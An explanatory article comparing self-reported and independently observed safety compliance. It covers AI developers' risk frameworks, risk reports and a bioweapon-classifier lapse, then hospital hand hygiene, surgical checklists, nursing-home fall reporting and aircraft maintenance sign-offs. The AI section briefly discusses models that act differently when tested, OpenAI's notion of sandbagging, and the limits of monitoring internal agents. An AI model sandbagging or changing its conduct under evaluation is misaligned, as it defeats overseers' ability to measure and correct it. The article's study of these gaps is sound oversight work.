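# AI developers' safety self-assessments compared with independently observed practice

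## What AI developers assess about themselves, and how a gap is measured

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They judge the safety of their own models by deciding which abilities would be dangerous, testing for them, and choosing and checking the safeguards. They then publish their conclusions. Each published conclusion is a self-assessment, which is a judgement by a person or organisation of how well its own practice meets a standard. A self-assessment is called an attestation if its maker signs it or submits it to someone who relies on it, such as a regulator or a customer.

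Few people outside the companies can check how far these verdicts differ from what an independent assessment would find, and the harms at issue are large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The verdicts also change. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe as very low. In August it corrected that rating to low after discovering that a safeguard had been off for eleven months on part of its traffic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Hospitals, aircraft maintenance shops and corporate security departments also report on their own practice, and researchers have had more chances to compare those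 reports with actual conduct.

### From a named danger to a published verdict

Developers publish safety frameworks that define which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The names and details vary, but most follow a similar sequence.

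A developer's self-assessment begins with a list of dangers. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to harm, tests can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, it would go beyond what people could already do with older tools, and it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the analysis behind each entry.

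Companies set thresholds only for the risks they choose to list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (ones that might act against the intentions of the people who run them) and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. The company covers cyberattacks in a second framework, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its compliance document for Californian and other legal requirements. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the omission odd but granted the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

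A threshold is the level of capability at which stronger protection is required. Some thresholds are defined only in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools, and OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

Other thresholds include numbers. Anthropic will treat its automated-research threshold as crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, and the threshold would be a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single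 year. The company has to estimate the baseline, which is how fast progress would have been without much help from AI.

Next the developer runs capability evaluations, tests meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show everything it can do. Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, but it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Test scores also do not always show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold, but said that the decision required more subjective assessment than it would like. That August, OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier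 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), from internal tests and expert opinion, that it could not rule out the highest of its cyber thresholds for Astra, a model then in development.

Developers then judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. Common safeguards include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones), monitoring of logs, extra checks on users, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its own protections presents the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, followed by a section on the safeguards' "overall sufficiency". Outsiders took part in the attacks through a bounty programme, but Anthropic itself drew the conclusion about sufficiency.

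Approval also stays within the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect board members. The board and the trust must themselves approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers already pose.

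Developers publish their self-assessments in two kinds of document. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report appears periodically and rates the risks from all the developer's models and activities. Anthropic published its first risk report under the current policy in February 2026 and has committed to one every three to six months. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes a review by the company's own model, Claude, of one risk assessment. The Next Web reports that Claude had access to internal messages and code, took 24 minutes, and found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and printed it alongside the section.

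In this sequence, the developer writes the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. It also builds the safeguard and decides whether it is sufficient. The developer can also decide whether the conditions for outside review have been met. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not assess its conclusions. The company, its officers or its governing bodies determine whether those conditions hold, although the Trust can request a review at any time. In the same policy, Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

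When a developer sets the criteria for its own safety assessment and judges whether it has met them, a pass is weak evidence that an outside assessor would reach the same verdict. The developer's verdict may still be correct. Developers know their systems better than anyone else does, and a candid insider can find faults that no outsider would.

### The gap as a number

Where a standard applies to many similar occasions, the difference between report and practice is easy to express. Let S be self-assessed compliance, the share of occasions on which people say they met the standard. Let O be observed compliance, the share on which an outside observer, a test or an automatic record finds that they met it. The gap is then

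G = S − O

in percentage points. A positive gap means that practice falls short of the account people give of it. A negative one means that they underrate themselves.

Take an invented laboratory that requires its staff to lock their computer screens whenever they leave their desks. Asked how often they do so, the staff say 90% of the time. An observer with a clipboard sits in the room for a week and records 60%. A hidden sensor, running in ordinary weeks, records 45%. The gap against the visible observer is 90 − 60 = 30 points. The full gap is 90 − 45 = 45 points. The missing 15 points are the observer effect, the change in people's behaviour when they know that someone is watching:

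full gap = visible gap + observer effect = 30 + 15 = 45.

O can be too high for the same reason that S is. An auditor with only the clipboard figures would miss a third of the gap and could not tell from those figures that anything was missing.

The subtraction is valid only if S and O cover the same people and occasions and apply the same standard. If the staff were thinking of leaving for lunch while the sensor counts every trip to the printer, part of the 45-point gap comes from the difference in definitions. Instrument errors can also distort the gap. If the sensor misses one locked screen in ten, a true rate of 50% would be recorded as 45%, and the real gap would be 40 points.

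An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's policy gives this as one reason the company cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misalignment. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean a model's ability and tendency to perform very differently in a safety test than under real conditions. Its framework calls for test methods that overcome this problem or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

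### How much of the activity a safeguard reaches

A safeguard can work very well and still protect much less than its test score suggests. Safeguard coverage is the share of relevant activity to which a safeguard in fact applies. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it sees, but sees only 80% of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, the filter stops

0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792,

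or about 79% of them. Of the 20.8% that get through, 20 points never met the filter and only 0.8 of a point got past it. Improving the filter from 99% to 99.9% would therefore gain less than one point overall, while extending it to 90% of the traffic would gain almost ten. The even spread is a generous assumption. If people with bad intentions look for the unfiltered route, and half of the dangerous requests arrive that way, the same filter stops just under 50%.

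The lapse behind Anthropic's corrected rating lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports. During that time, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

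Anthropic later used another model to check everything those people had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the lapse is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist unnoticed. The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so it left out the traffic that the filter missed. No test of the filter's accuracy would have exposed this error.

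### Four faults that look alike

Practice may fall short of a published statement because the statement was false. A system card that reported a test nobody had run would be false, whether its writer lied or trusted a careless colleague. To detect this, an outsider needs to see the underlying record or repeat the test.

Other statements are true of only part of the activity. OpenAI could truthfully say in 2026 that it monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), written after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it disclosed that this monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used software tools. OpenAI has since widened the requirement. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which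 helps explain why a company might not monitor everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* likewise describes extending monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use in which its frontier models act as agents. Assessing such a claim requires knowing what share "most" refers to.

A developer's self-assessment may also be accurate but rest on a weak standard. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat of concern. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report found that the company's models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Both findings can be correct, so a compliance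 check would not settle the disagreement, which is about where the threshold should be.

Mowshowitz regards expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. More generally, Mowshowitz expects leading developers to rewrite or sidestep a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically has not. If so, published thresholds are a poor guide to what developers will do. Outside graders have also criticised the frameworks for vague commitments.

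Finally, a statement that was true when it was made may now be out of date. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that approach. The current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful to set the pace. It is therefore wrong to quote the 2023 pledge as current practice. Risk reports go out of date faster. The August 2026 edition describes the position on 15 July.

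These faults can occur together. Anthropic's classifiers ran on other traffic during the eleven months, so a claim that they were running would have been true of part of the activity. The company also later judged the "very low" rating to be mistaken.

### Why AI evidence seldom gives a percentage

The formula requires a rate on both sides, but AI safety verdicts are typically words such as "low" or "very low", which can't be subtracted. Many of the judgements also concern a single event, such as whether a given model has crossed a threshold, so there is no set of occasions from which to calculate a rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This difference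 between self-assessment and outside judgement is real and has a direction, but the formula can't give its size.

Outside assessors often cannot publish their evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Even full publication would not have produced a precise figure, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain.

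Some reviews include no independent observation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. Such reviewers can find weak reasoning, but they cannot provide an independent observation, because their facts come from the organisation that wrote the self-assessment. Records may also be missing. On the feedback platforms, the setting that disabled the filter also kept the traffic out of every review system.

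Much of what the public knows about these lapses comes from the developers' own disclosures. The Next Web observed in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards. Mowshowitz would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to reveal them all. A developer with nothing to disclose may have made fewer mistakes or looked less hard for them. Ranking companies by the number of lapses they admit would penalize those that search and publish.

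## Health care: what staff and hospitals report, and what observers see

Health care can supply both a self-reported rate and an observed rate for the same safety practice, which AI developers mostly can't. Hospital staff clean their hands many times in a shift, the same rule applies each time, and anyone nearby can see whether they follow it. The usual rule is the World Health Organization's "five moments for hand hygiene", under which staff should disinfect their hands before touching a patient, before an aseptic task (one that has to stay free of germs, such as changing a dressing), after exposure to body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings.

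### Hand hygiene in six German hospitals

*Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?* (Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues, 2022) compared staff's own estimates with direct observation in nine surgical clinics at six German hospitals, as part of WACH, a trial on preventing wound infections. Between March and October 2019, 93 physicians and 225 nurses filled in a 94-item questionnaire. It first asked them for the overall percentage of required occasions on which they disinfected their hands. Five later questions asked for the percentage at each of the five moments when disinfection is required. Because some moments come up more often than others, the researchers weighted the five answers by frequencies from published observation studies to get a second overall figure for each person.

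The hospitals' infection-control teams openly observed staff during ward rounds between October 2018 and August 2020 and recorded 2,421 opportunities for physicians and 971 for nurses.

| | Physicians' estimate | Observed | Gap (points) | Nurses' estimate | Observed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, single question | 87.2% | 59.1% | 28.1 | 84.4% | 65.9% | 18.5 |
| Overall, from the five questions | 84.1% | 59.1% | 25.0 | 85.5% | 65.9% | 19.6 |
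| Before touching a patient | 81.0% | 56.9% | 24.1 | 82.4% | 65.0% | 17.4 |
| Before an aseptic task | 93.4% | 31.7% | 61.7 | 92.7% | 55.5% | 37.2 |
| After exposure to body fluids | 98.0% | 52.0% | 46.0 | 96.4% | 63.0% | 33.4 |
| After touching a patient | 87.5% | 75.2% | 12.3 | 87.8% | 74.2% | 13.6 |
| After touching the surroundings | 71.1% | 55.6% | 15.5 | 76.8% | 67.2% | 9.6 |

Nurses and physicians both overestimated themselves at every moment. Observers saw a clear difference between the two groups, with nurses 6.8 points ahead overall, but the groups' overall self-estimates did not differ significantly. A manager with only the questionnaires would have had no reason to think physicians needed more attention than nurses.

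Lamping and colleagues tested two hypotheses, one of which was that people overestimate their compliance most where complying is hardest. The reasoning is that someone who doesn't know their own rate will guess near the average, which is too high for a difficult task and too low for an easy one. Across the five moments, the gap grew as observed compliance fell. The correlation was −0.88 for physicians, which was just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.049), and −0.81 for nurses, which was not significant (p = 0.093).

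Each of those correlations rests on five data points, and part of the pattern is arithmetic, because someone whose true rate is 32% can overestimate it by up to 68 points, while someone at 75% can overestimate by only 25. When the researchers recalculated each gap as a share of the largest gap possible, the correlations shrank to about −0.6 and were no longer significant. The data support the simpler finding that staff did not lower their estimates where their practice was worst. Physicians' observed rate was lowest before aseptic tasks, at 31.7%, but their estimate for that moment was their second highest.

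Lamping and colleagues' main hypothesis was that a single overall question would produce a higher figure than five specific ones, because it requires people to average in their heads. Physicians' figure was 3.1 points higher on the single question (p = 0.041), but nurses' was slightly lower. An exploratory analysis traced the effect to orthopaedic and trauma surgeons, who rated themselves at 89.9% on the single question and 81.7% on the five. For physicians as a group, asking the five specific questions reduced a 28-point gap by about three points.

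The survey's main weakness is its response rate of about 30%. The researchers could not match individuals' answers to their conduct, so if more careful staff were more likely to respond, some of the gap comes from comparing different people. Observation covered only ward rounds, but the questions covered all work. The pandemic may have narrowed the gap, because about a fifth of the observed opportunities came after it began, when staff may have been cleaning their hands more often. Without those opportunities, observed compliance falls to 58.6% for physicians and 61.1% for nurses, and the gaps on the single question widen to 28.6 and 23.3 points.

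These gaps vary widely in size. Lamping and colleagues found only two earlier studies that gave both self-reported and observed hand hygiene as percentages. In Thailand, staff reported 82.4% and observers recorded 23.2%, a gap of 59 percentage points. In three large German hospitals, the figures were 76.9% and 74.9%, a gap of two percentage points.

### Clinical guidelines more generally

Clinicians overestimate how well they follow other guidelines too. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) found 326 studies, published from 1980 to mid-1996, of whether clinicians followed official recommendations. Twenty used both a self-report and an objective measure, and in ten of those the two could be compared. The ten studies covered cancer screening, caesarean sections, and drugs for heart attacks, childhood diarrhoea and anxiety,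 among other things, but not hand hygiene. Most of the clinicians were physicians.

The reviewers took self-reports from interviews and questionnaires, and objective rates from medical records, billing and discharge data, prescriptions, or observation, which in two studies was done by actors posing as patients. They excluded studies that used filmed consultations because clinicians who know they are being filmed may change what they do.

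The ten studies yielded 37 comparisons of self-reported and measured adherence. Self-reported adherence was higher in 87% of them, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points. That is close to the gap among the German physicians, although the tasks, countries and kinds of measurement differed.

Three of the five exceptions came from a single study of how doctors try to prevent sexually transmitted diseases, an especially sensitive subject. The other two concerned general practitioners. The reviewers believed these doctors didn't know the guideline, which would have given them less reason to say they followed it.

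Ten studies is a small sample, and medical records are an imperfect measure. A doctor may examine a patient's breasts and not record it, in which case the comparison counts a truthful answer as an exaggeration. Adams and colleagues accepted that this happens but doubted that it could explain differences so large and so consistent across several kinds of record. They argued that journals should stop publishing studies that measure adherence by self-report alone, which made up 41% of the field by 1995.

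### When an auditor is in sight

The German observers stood in full view, as hospital auditors usually do. Infection-control specialists widely consider direct observation by trained people the gold standard, according to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, which presents the views of an expert task force. It also identifies the method's main weakness, the observer effect, which medical researchers call the Hawthorne effect. To measure this effect, researchers need a second instrument that keeps recording after the auditor leaves.

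In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used soap and hand-rub dispensers that logged every press. For eight months, the system covered two inpatient units of a Canadian teaching hospital and tracked the location of the hospital's auditors. The researchers could compare the use of dispensers that an auditor could see with the use of dispensers out of sight at the same moment, and with the use of the same dispensers at other times.

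Dispensers within an auditor's view recorded 3.75 uses an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of view at the same time. The dispensers in view had recorded 1.07 uses an hour the previous week and 1.50 in the five minutes before the auditors arrived, so a coincidental busy spell is unlikely to explain the increase. Inside patients' rooms, where auditors seldom went, the rate did not change significantly.

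*Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (Medical Xpress, 2014), the hospital's own account, adds that the analysis covered 12 audits and that 60 staff had volunteered for the monitoring. The auditors wore white coats and did not announce themselves. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew the research question.

The dispensers counted how often people cleaned their hands but not how often they should have, so the counts can't be converted into a compliance rate, and a threefold rise in use does not mean that compliance tripled. The counts also come from the corridors of two units in one hospital.

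An electronic system in an intensive care unit in São Paulo also counted hand hygiene opportunities. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, human observers recorded compliance on 64.7% of 484 opportunities, while the devices recorded 70.6% of 490 at the same time. When no observer was there, an enhanced version of the system recorded 40.3% of 26,421. The observer effect is therefore 24 points measured from the human figure, or 30 from the electronic one. The devices covered only two rooms. They also ran day and night, so part of the difference may reflect the hours when observers visited.

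Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, tried a simpler design in a German intensive care unit. A trained student observed openly in two rooms on ten mornings and found that staff followed 70% of the WHO's indications. Wi-Fi dispensers recorded an average of 3.9 uses per patient per hour during those sessions and 2.6 in the same rooms on mornings without an observer. From this the researchers estimated that unobserved compliance was about 53%, after cutting the observed rate by 24%. Their own counts imply a larger cut. A fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a third, which gives

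70% × (2.6 / 3.9) ≈ 47%.

The observer effect is therefore 17 points by their estimate and 23 points by their counts. Both figures assume that staff needed to clean their hands as often on unobserved mornings as on observed ones, and both come from one morning shift in one unit.

The German survey's 28-point gap for physicians is a visible gap, and nobody measured the observer effect in those clinics. The full gap would be about 45 points if that effect were 17 points, and just over 52 if it were 24, as in São Paulo. These are rough estimates at best, because intensive care differs from a surgical ward round.

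The effect also fades quickly. In Rahe and colleagues' unit, dispenser use returned to its earlier level as soon as the student left. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) also found a short-lived effect in *Out of sight, out of mind*. Who is watching may matter as well. Over the years, a well-known hygiene specialist had regularly recorded 80–85% compliance in the unit where the student recorded 70%. The hospital could have published either number as its observed compliance, and both were well above the level when no observer was present.

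Visible audits may still be useful. Michael Gardam, senior author of the Canadian study, told Medical Xpress that the audits had helped draw attention to hand hygiene, and Srigley thought that auditors could teach staff on the spot. Rahe and colleagues are more sceptical. Their unit had already had years of training, reminders and feedback, and they saw no lasting improvement from observation. Staff cleaned their hands whenever the student was there, so they clearly knew what to do.

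### The surgical checklist on paper and in the operating room

Hospitals usually measure their compliance by counting entries in their records rather than estimating it from memory. The WHO's surgical safety checklist is a typical case. The operating team is supposed to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, and to confirm a series of points aloud. A completed form is meant to show that the team did so.

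Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed operations at a specialist children's hospital and found poor adherence to the individual checklist items. In most operations, the team went through only four of the 13. If a hospital recorded such an operation as having a completed checklist, its records would overstate adherence by 69 percentage points. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist and explained it to staff. Their evidence comes from a single hospital. If the operating teams knew they were being watched, their usual practice may have been worse.

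A US hospital had reported 97.6% compliance with its checklist, but an audio audit of its operating rooms found precise execution 73.6% of the time, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Some of the 24-point gap may reflect a stricter standard in the audit, since a team that skipped one item could pass in the hospital's count and fail on the recording. Audio recordings also miss nods and gestures.

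A hospital can truthfully report high compliance with a surgical checklist by counting how often its teams start the list rather than how often they finish it. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, covered 13 studies of compliance. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but completion rates varied widely between studies, and teams performed the last stage, before the patient leaves the operating room, less than half the time.

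A bad result of this kind needn't mean that anyone falsified a record. The patient-safety organisation ECRI (2014) described a children's hospital that expected its surgeons to lead the checklist but had never specified their role. Over two years the hospital adapted the checklist to its needs, clarified the definitions and standardised the procedure. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations.

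### Falls that nursing homes leave out

US nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients must regularly report on each resident to the government, using a standard assessment called the Minimum Data Set. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must file an assessment within weeks and state whether the resident has had a fall with a major injury, such as a broken bone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, uses the answers to calculate fall rates, which it publishes to help families choose a home. The rates for long-stay residents also count towards each home's star rating. Because homes report their own residents' falls, a home that omits one looks safer.

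The hospital that treats the injury sends its own bill to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The claim includes codes for the injury and its cause, and the hospital has no stake in the nursing home's rating. Researchers can match the claim with the nursing home's record for the same person and dates.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, measured how often nursing homes across the United States reported residents' major injury falls from 2011 to 2015. They counted only falls the home could hardly have missed, where the resident went to hospital from the home and returned to the same home within a day of discharge. The homes had reported 57.5% of these 150,828 falls. An assessment that mentions no such fall amounts to a statement that none occurred, so self-assessed compliance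 for these cases is in effect 100%, which is 42.5 points above the observed rate.

Homes did report some of the missing falls, but not as falls with a major injury. The assessment has a separate question about whether the resident has had any fall, and Sanghavi and colleagues' figures for different groups of residents, when combined, show that homes answered yes for about 77% of the major-injury falls. So homes did not report about 23% as falls, and they reported roughly another 19% as falls but not as ones with a major injury. A home may not know about a fracture until the hospital finds it, but the residents in the study came back to the same home, and the rules allow homes to correct an assessment later.

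The form also asks about falls in the month before a resident first arrived. The home isn't responsible for these falls and has to learn about them from relatives and medical records, yet homes reported 94.3% of them. Carelessness alone can't easily explain why homes reported these falls more completely than falls in their own care. Sanghavi and colleagues suggested that homes may underreport falls they could be held responsible for, but said staff may also simply fill in admission forms more carefully than discharge forms.

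Homes also omitted falls unevenly, reporting 62.9% of those among long-stay residents but 47.2% among short-stay residents, and 59.0% among white residents but 46.4% among others. If every home had omitted the same share, the published rates would be too low but would still rank the homes correctly. The correlation between the published fall rates and those in hospital claims was only 0.22, so either rate accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. According to claims, the fifth of homes with the most falls averaged 6.0 per 100 residents and the fifth with the fewest averaged 1.1, yet their average quality ratings were almost the same, at 4.03 and 4.22 stars out of five.

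The inspector general of the US health department later repeated the exercise. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) found that homes failed to report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put a resident in hospital between July 2022 and June 2023. The methods differ in detail, but homes reported 57.5% of falls in the earlier study and 56.5% in this one, so there is no sign of improvement over about a decade in which CMS was publishing homes' fall rates.

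Homes with published fall rates of 2% or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that the inspectors found in the claims, while homes with rates of 5% or more had failed to report about a third. Part of this difference is automatic, because each unreported fall lowers a home's published rate. Either way, a family choosing a home can't tell from a low rate alone whether the home had few falls or reported few of them. One large nonprofit home in New York had 13 such falls and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top overall rating of five stars.

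Both studies cover only falls serious enough for a Medicare-funded hospital stay, so they do not show how well homes report less serious ones. Coding mistakes in the claims could have added some falls and hidden others. The inspectors did not investigate why homes left falls out, and their 43% includes any that staff honestly misjudged. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that agencies caring for people in their own homes had similarly left out 55% of comparable falls.

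In 2014 CMS audited assessments at 25 nursing homes that had volunteered, comparing them with the homes' medical records. For falls with major injury, the two disagreed in 26% of the assessments reviewed. Sanghavi and colleagues point out that audits of this kind draw their cases from the assessments, so they may miss events that the home never entered. Hospital claims gave researchers a list of falls that didn't depend on the nursing homes' own reporting.

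CMS is revising its fall measure to use claims as well as nursing homes' own reports. It also accepted two recommendations from the HHS Office of Inspector General, to make the homes' data on falls more complete and to consider similar changes to other quality measures. The office lists both as unimplemented and expects the next update in January 2027.

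## Aviation maintenance: signed records compared with the work done

Aircraft technicians sign for the jobs they do, and each signature is an attestation to the airline and its regulator. The technician works from a task card, and a maintenance manual sets out the steps. If the technician has no licence for that type of aircraft, a licensed engineer certifies the work. On some tasks a second engineer also inspects the result and countersigns. The airline relies on these records when it returns the aircraft to service, often because nobody can see the work any more, as when a technician has tightened a bolt behind a panel that is now closed.

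### Where the signature can part from the work

Licensed engineers sometimes sign for work they have not seen. ATSB (2001), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's analysis of a survey of such engineers, includes an account from one who had to certify the work of colleagues who weren't licensed for the aircraft. One colleague had removed enough screws to lift the edge of a panel and look behind it, then left it unfastened. When the engineer came to sign, the access stands were gone, and the few screws visible from the ground made the panel look secure. Another engineer and the pilot also missed the loose panel before the flight, and the aircraft landed without it.

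A second inspection can miss an error even when the inspector does look. In another Australian case, someone installing an overhauled engine in an agricultural aircraft crossed two lines at the fuel control unit. A different engineer checked the connections and did not notice the mistake. The engine failed shortly after take-off on a test flight, and the pilot made an emergency landing.

An engineer can truthfully sign that a procedure was followed even though the work left a fault, because manuals contain mistakes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes an engineer who followed a service procedure exactly, but the aircraft system did not work afterwards. The manufacturer had already issued a correction, but the engineer's company had not passed it on to staff. A functional test revealed the fault before the aircraft flew.

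Technicians and managers also disagree about what a signature means. McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000), in *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, studied four organisations working under European rules. Some technicians told interviewers that they signed for the airworthiness of the aircraft, not for having followed the prescribed steps. Managers believed that technicians should follow the procedures exactly, though they often acknowledged that this would hugely delay production. Managers would therefore consider a signature false if the technician had made a sound repair by an unofficial method, while some technicians would consider it truthful.

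### What technicians tell researchers

McDonald and colleagues surveyed technicians as they came back from an aircraft or returned a task card to its rack. The technicians filled in 286 questionnaires about the task they had just finished, and 34% said they had not followed the official procedure. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45%) or a quicker one (43%). Poor instructions may also explain some departures, because technicians who had read the manual but not followed it were more likely to say that the task card or the necessary steps were unclear, or that they had used guesswork or trial and error.

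If all of those technicians had signed that they followed the manual, the records would show 100% compliance, compared with 66% by the technicians' own account. The difference of 34 percentage points is between what technicians sign and what they tell a researcher. It isn't a gap in the strict sense, because nobody observed the work.

The share of technicians who admitted departing from the procedure ranged from 30% to 47% across the four companies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The companies checked their work in very different ways. At two of them, auditors examined documents and premises but did not watch or sample the work. These two companies had the lowest and highest rates of admitted departures. Only one company's auditors followed a job from start to finish, sometimes observing the technicians, and its rate was 37%. McDonald and colleagues concluded that technicians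 share a professional culture that is largely independent of their employer. The figures could also reflect franker answers at some companies than at others.

*Aircraft Maintenance Safety Survey*, a larger Australian study by Hobbs and Williamson, reports the answers of 1,359 people, nearly all licensed engineers, to a questionnaire sent out in September 1998. The questionnaire listed 48 shortcuts and mistakes and asked how often respondents had done each one in the last year or so, on a scale from "never" to "very often". The table adds up the answers for the acts most directly relevant to the records.

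| Act in the last year or so | At least very rarely | Often or very often |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consult the manual on a familiar job | 91.2% | 39.6% |
| Did not document a small job | 87.6% | 21.2% |
| Forgot to sign off a task | 76.5% | 2.6% |
| Disconnected a part to make a job easier and did not document it | 72.2% | 8.9% |
| Corrected a colleague's error without documenting it, to keep them out of trouble | 63.4% | 3.8% |
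| Signed for someone else's job without checking it | 58.1% | 10.7% |
| Signed off a task before it was complete | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| Skipped a required functional check or engine run for lack of time | 30.8% | 1.5% |

These are shares of people, not tasks, so they can't be compared with the 34% in the European study. An engineer who signed off one unfinished job all year counts the same in the middle column as one who did it every month. The records were also wrong in other ways. When engineers forget to sign off a finished task, the record makes the work look unfinished. When they quietly correct a colleague's mistake, the aircraft is sound, but their employer never learns of the mistake.

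Hobbs and Williamson found that 69% of the engineers thought it was sometimes necessary to bend the rules to get a job done. Only 38% believed their managers discouraged shortcuts, while the others thought managers tolerated them or didn't know.

Engineers who had been involved in an airworthiness problem during the year reported more shortcuts than average. They did not report more memory lapses or mistakes, which suggests that they weren't just franker about everything. The survey can't establish that the shortcuts caused the problems. Its response rate was about 29%, and engineers with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

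### Why the questionnaires revealed more than the records

Aircraft maintenance staff reported departures from procedure in questionnaires that they had left out of signed records, whereas observers found that staff in the German hospitals had described their own practice too favourably in a questionnaire. The difference is partly due to who receives the answer. A technician who writes on a task card that a step was skipped admits this to their employer, and the ATSB found that some maintenance organisations imposed financial and other penalties even for honest mistakes. The ATSB did not link the incidents described in its survey to particular people or companies, and McDonald and colleagues did not name the four organisations they studied.

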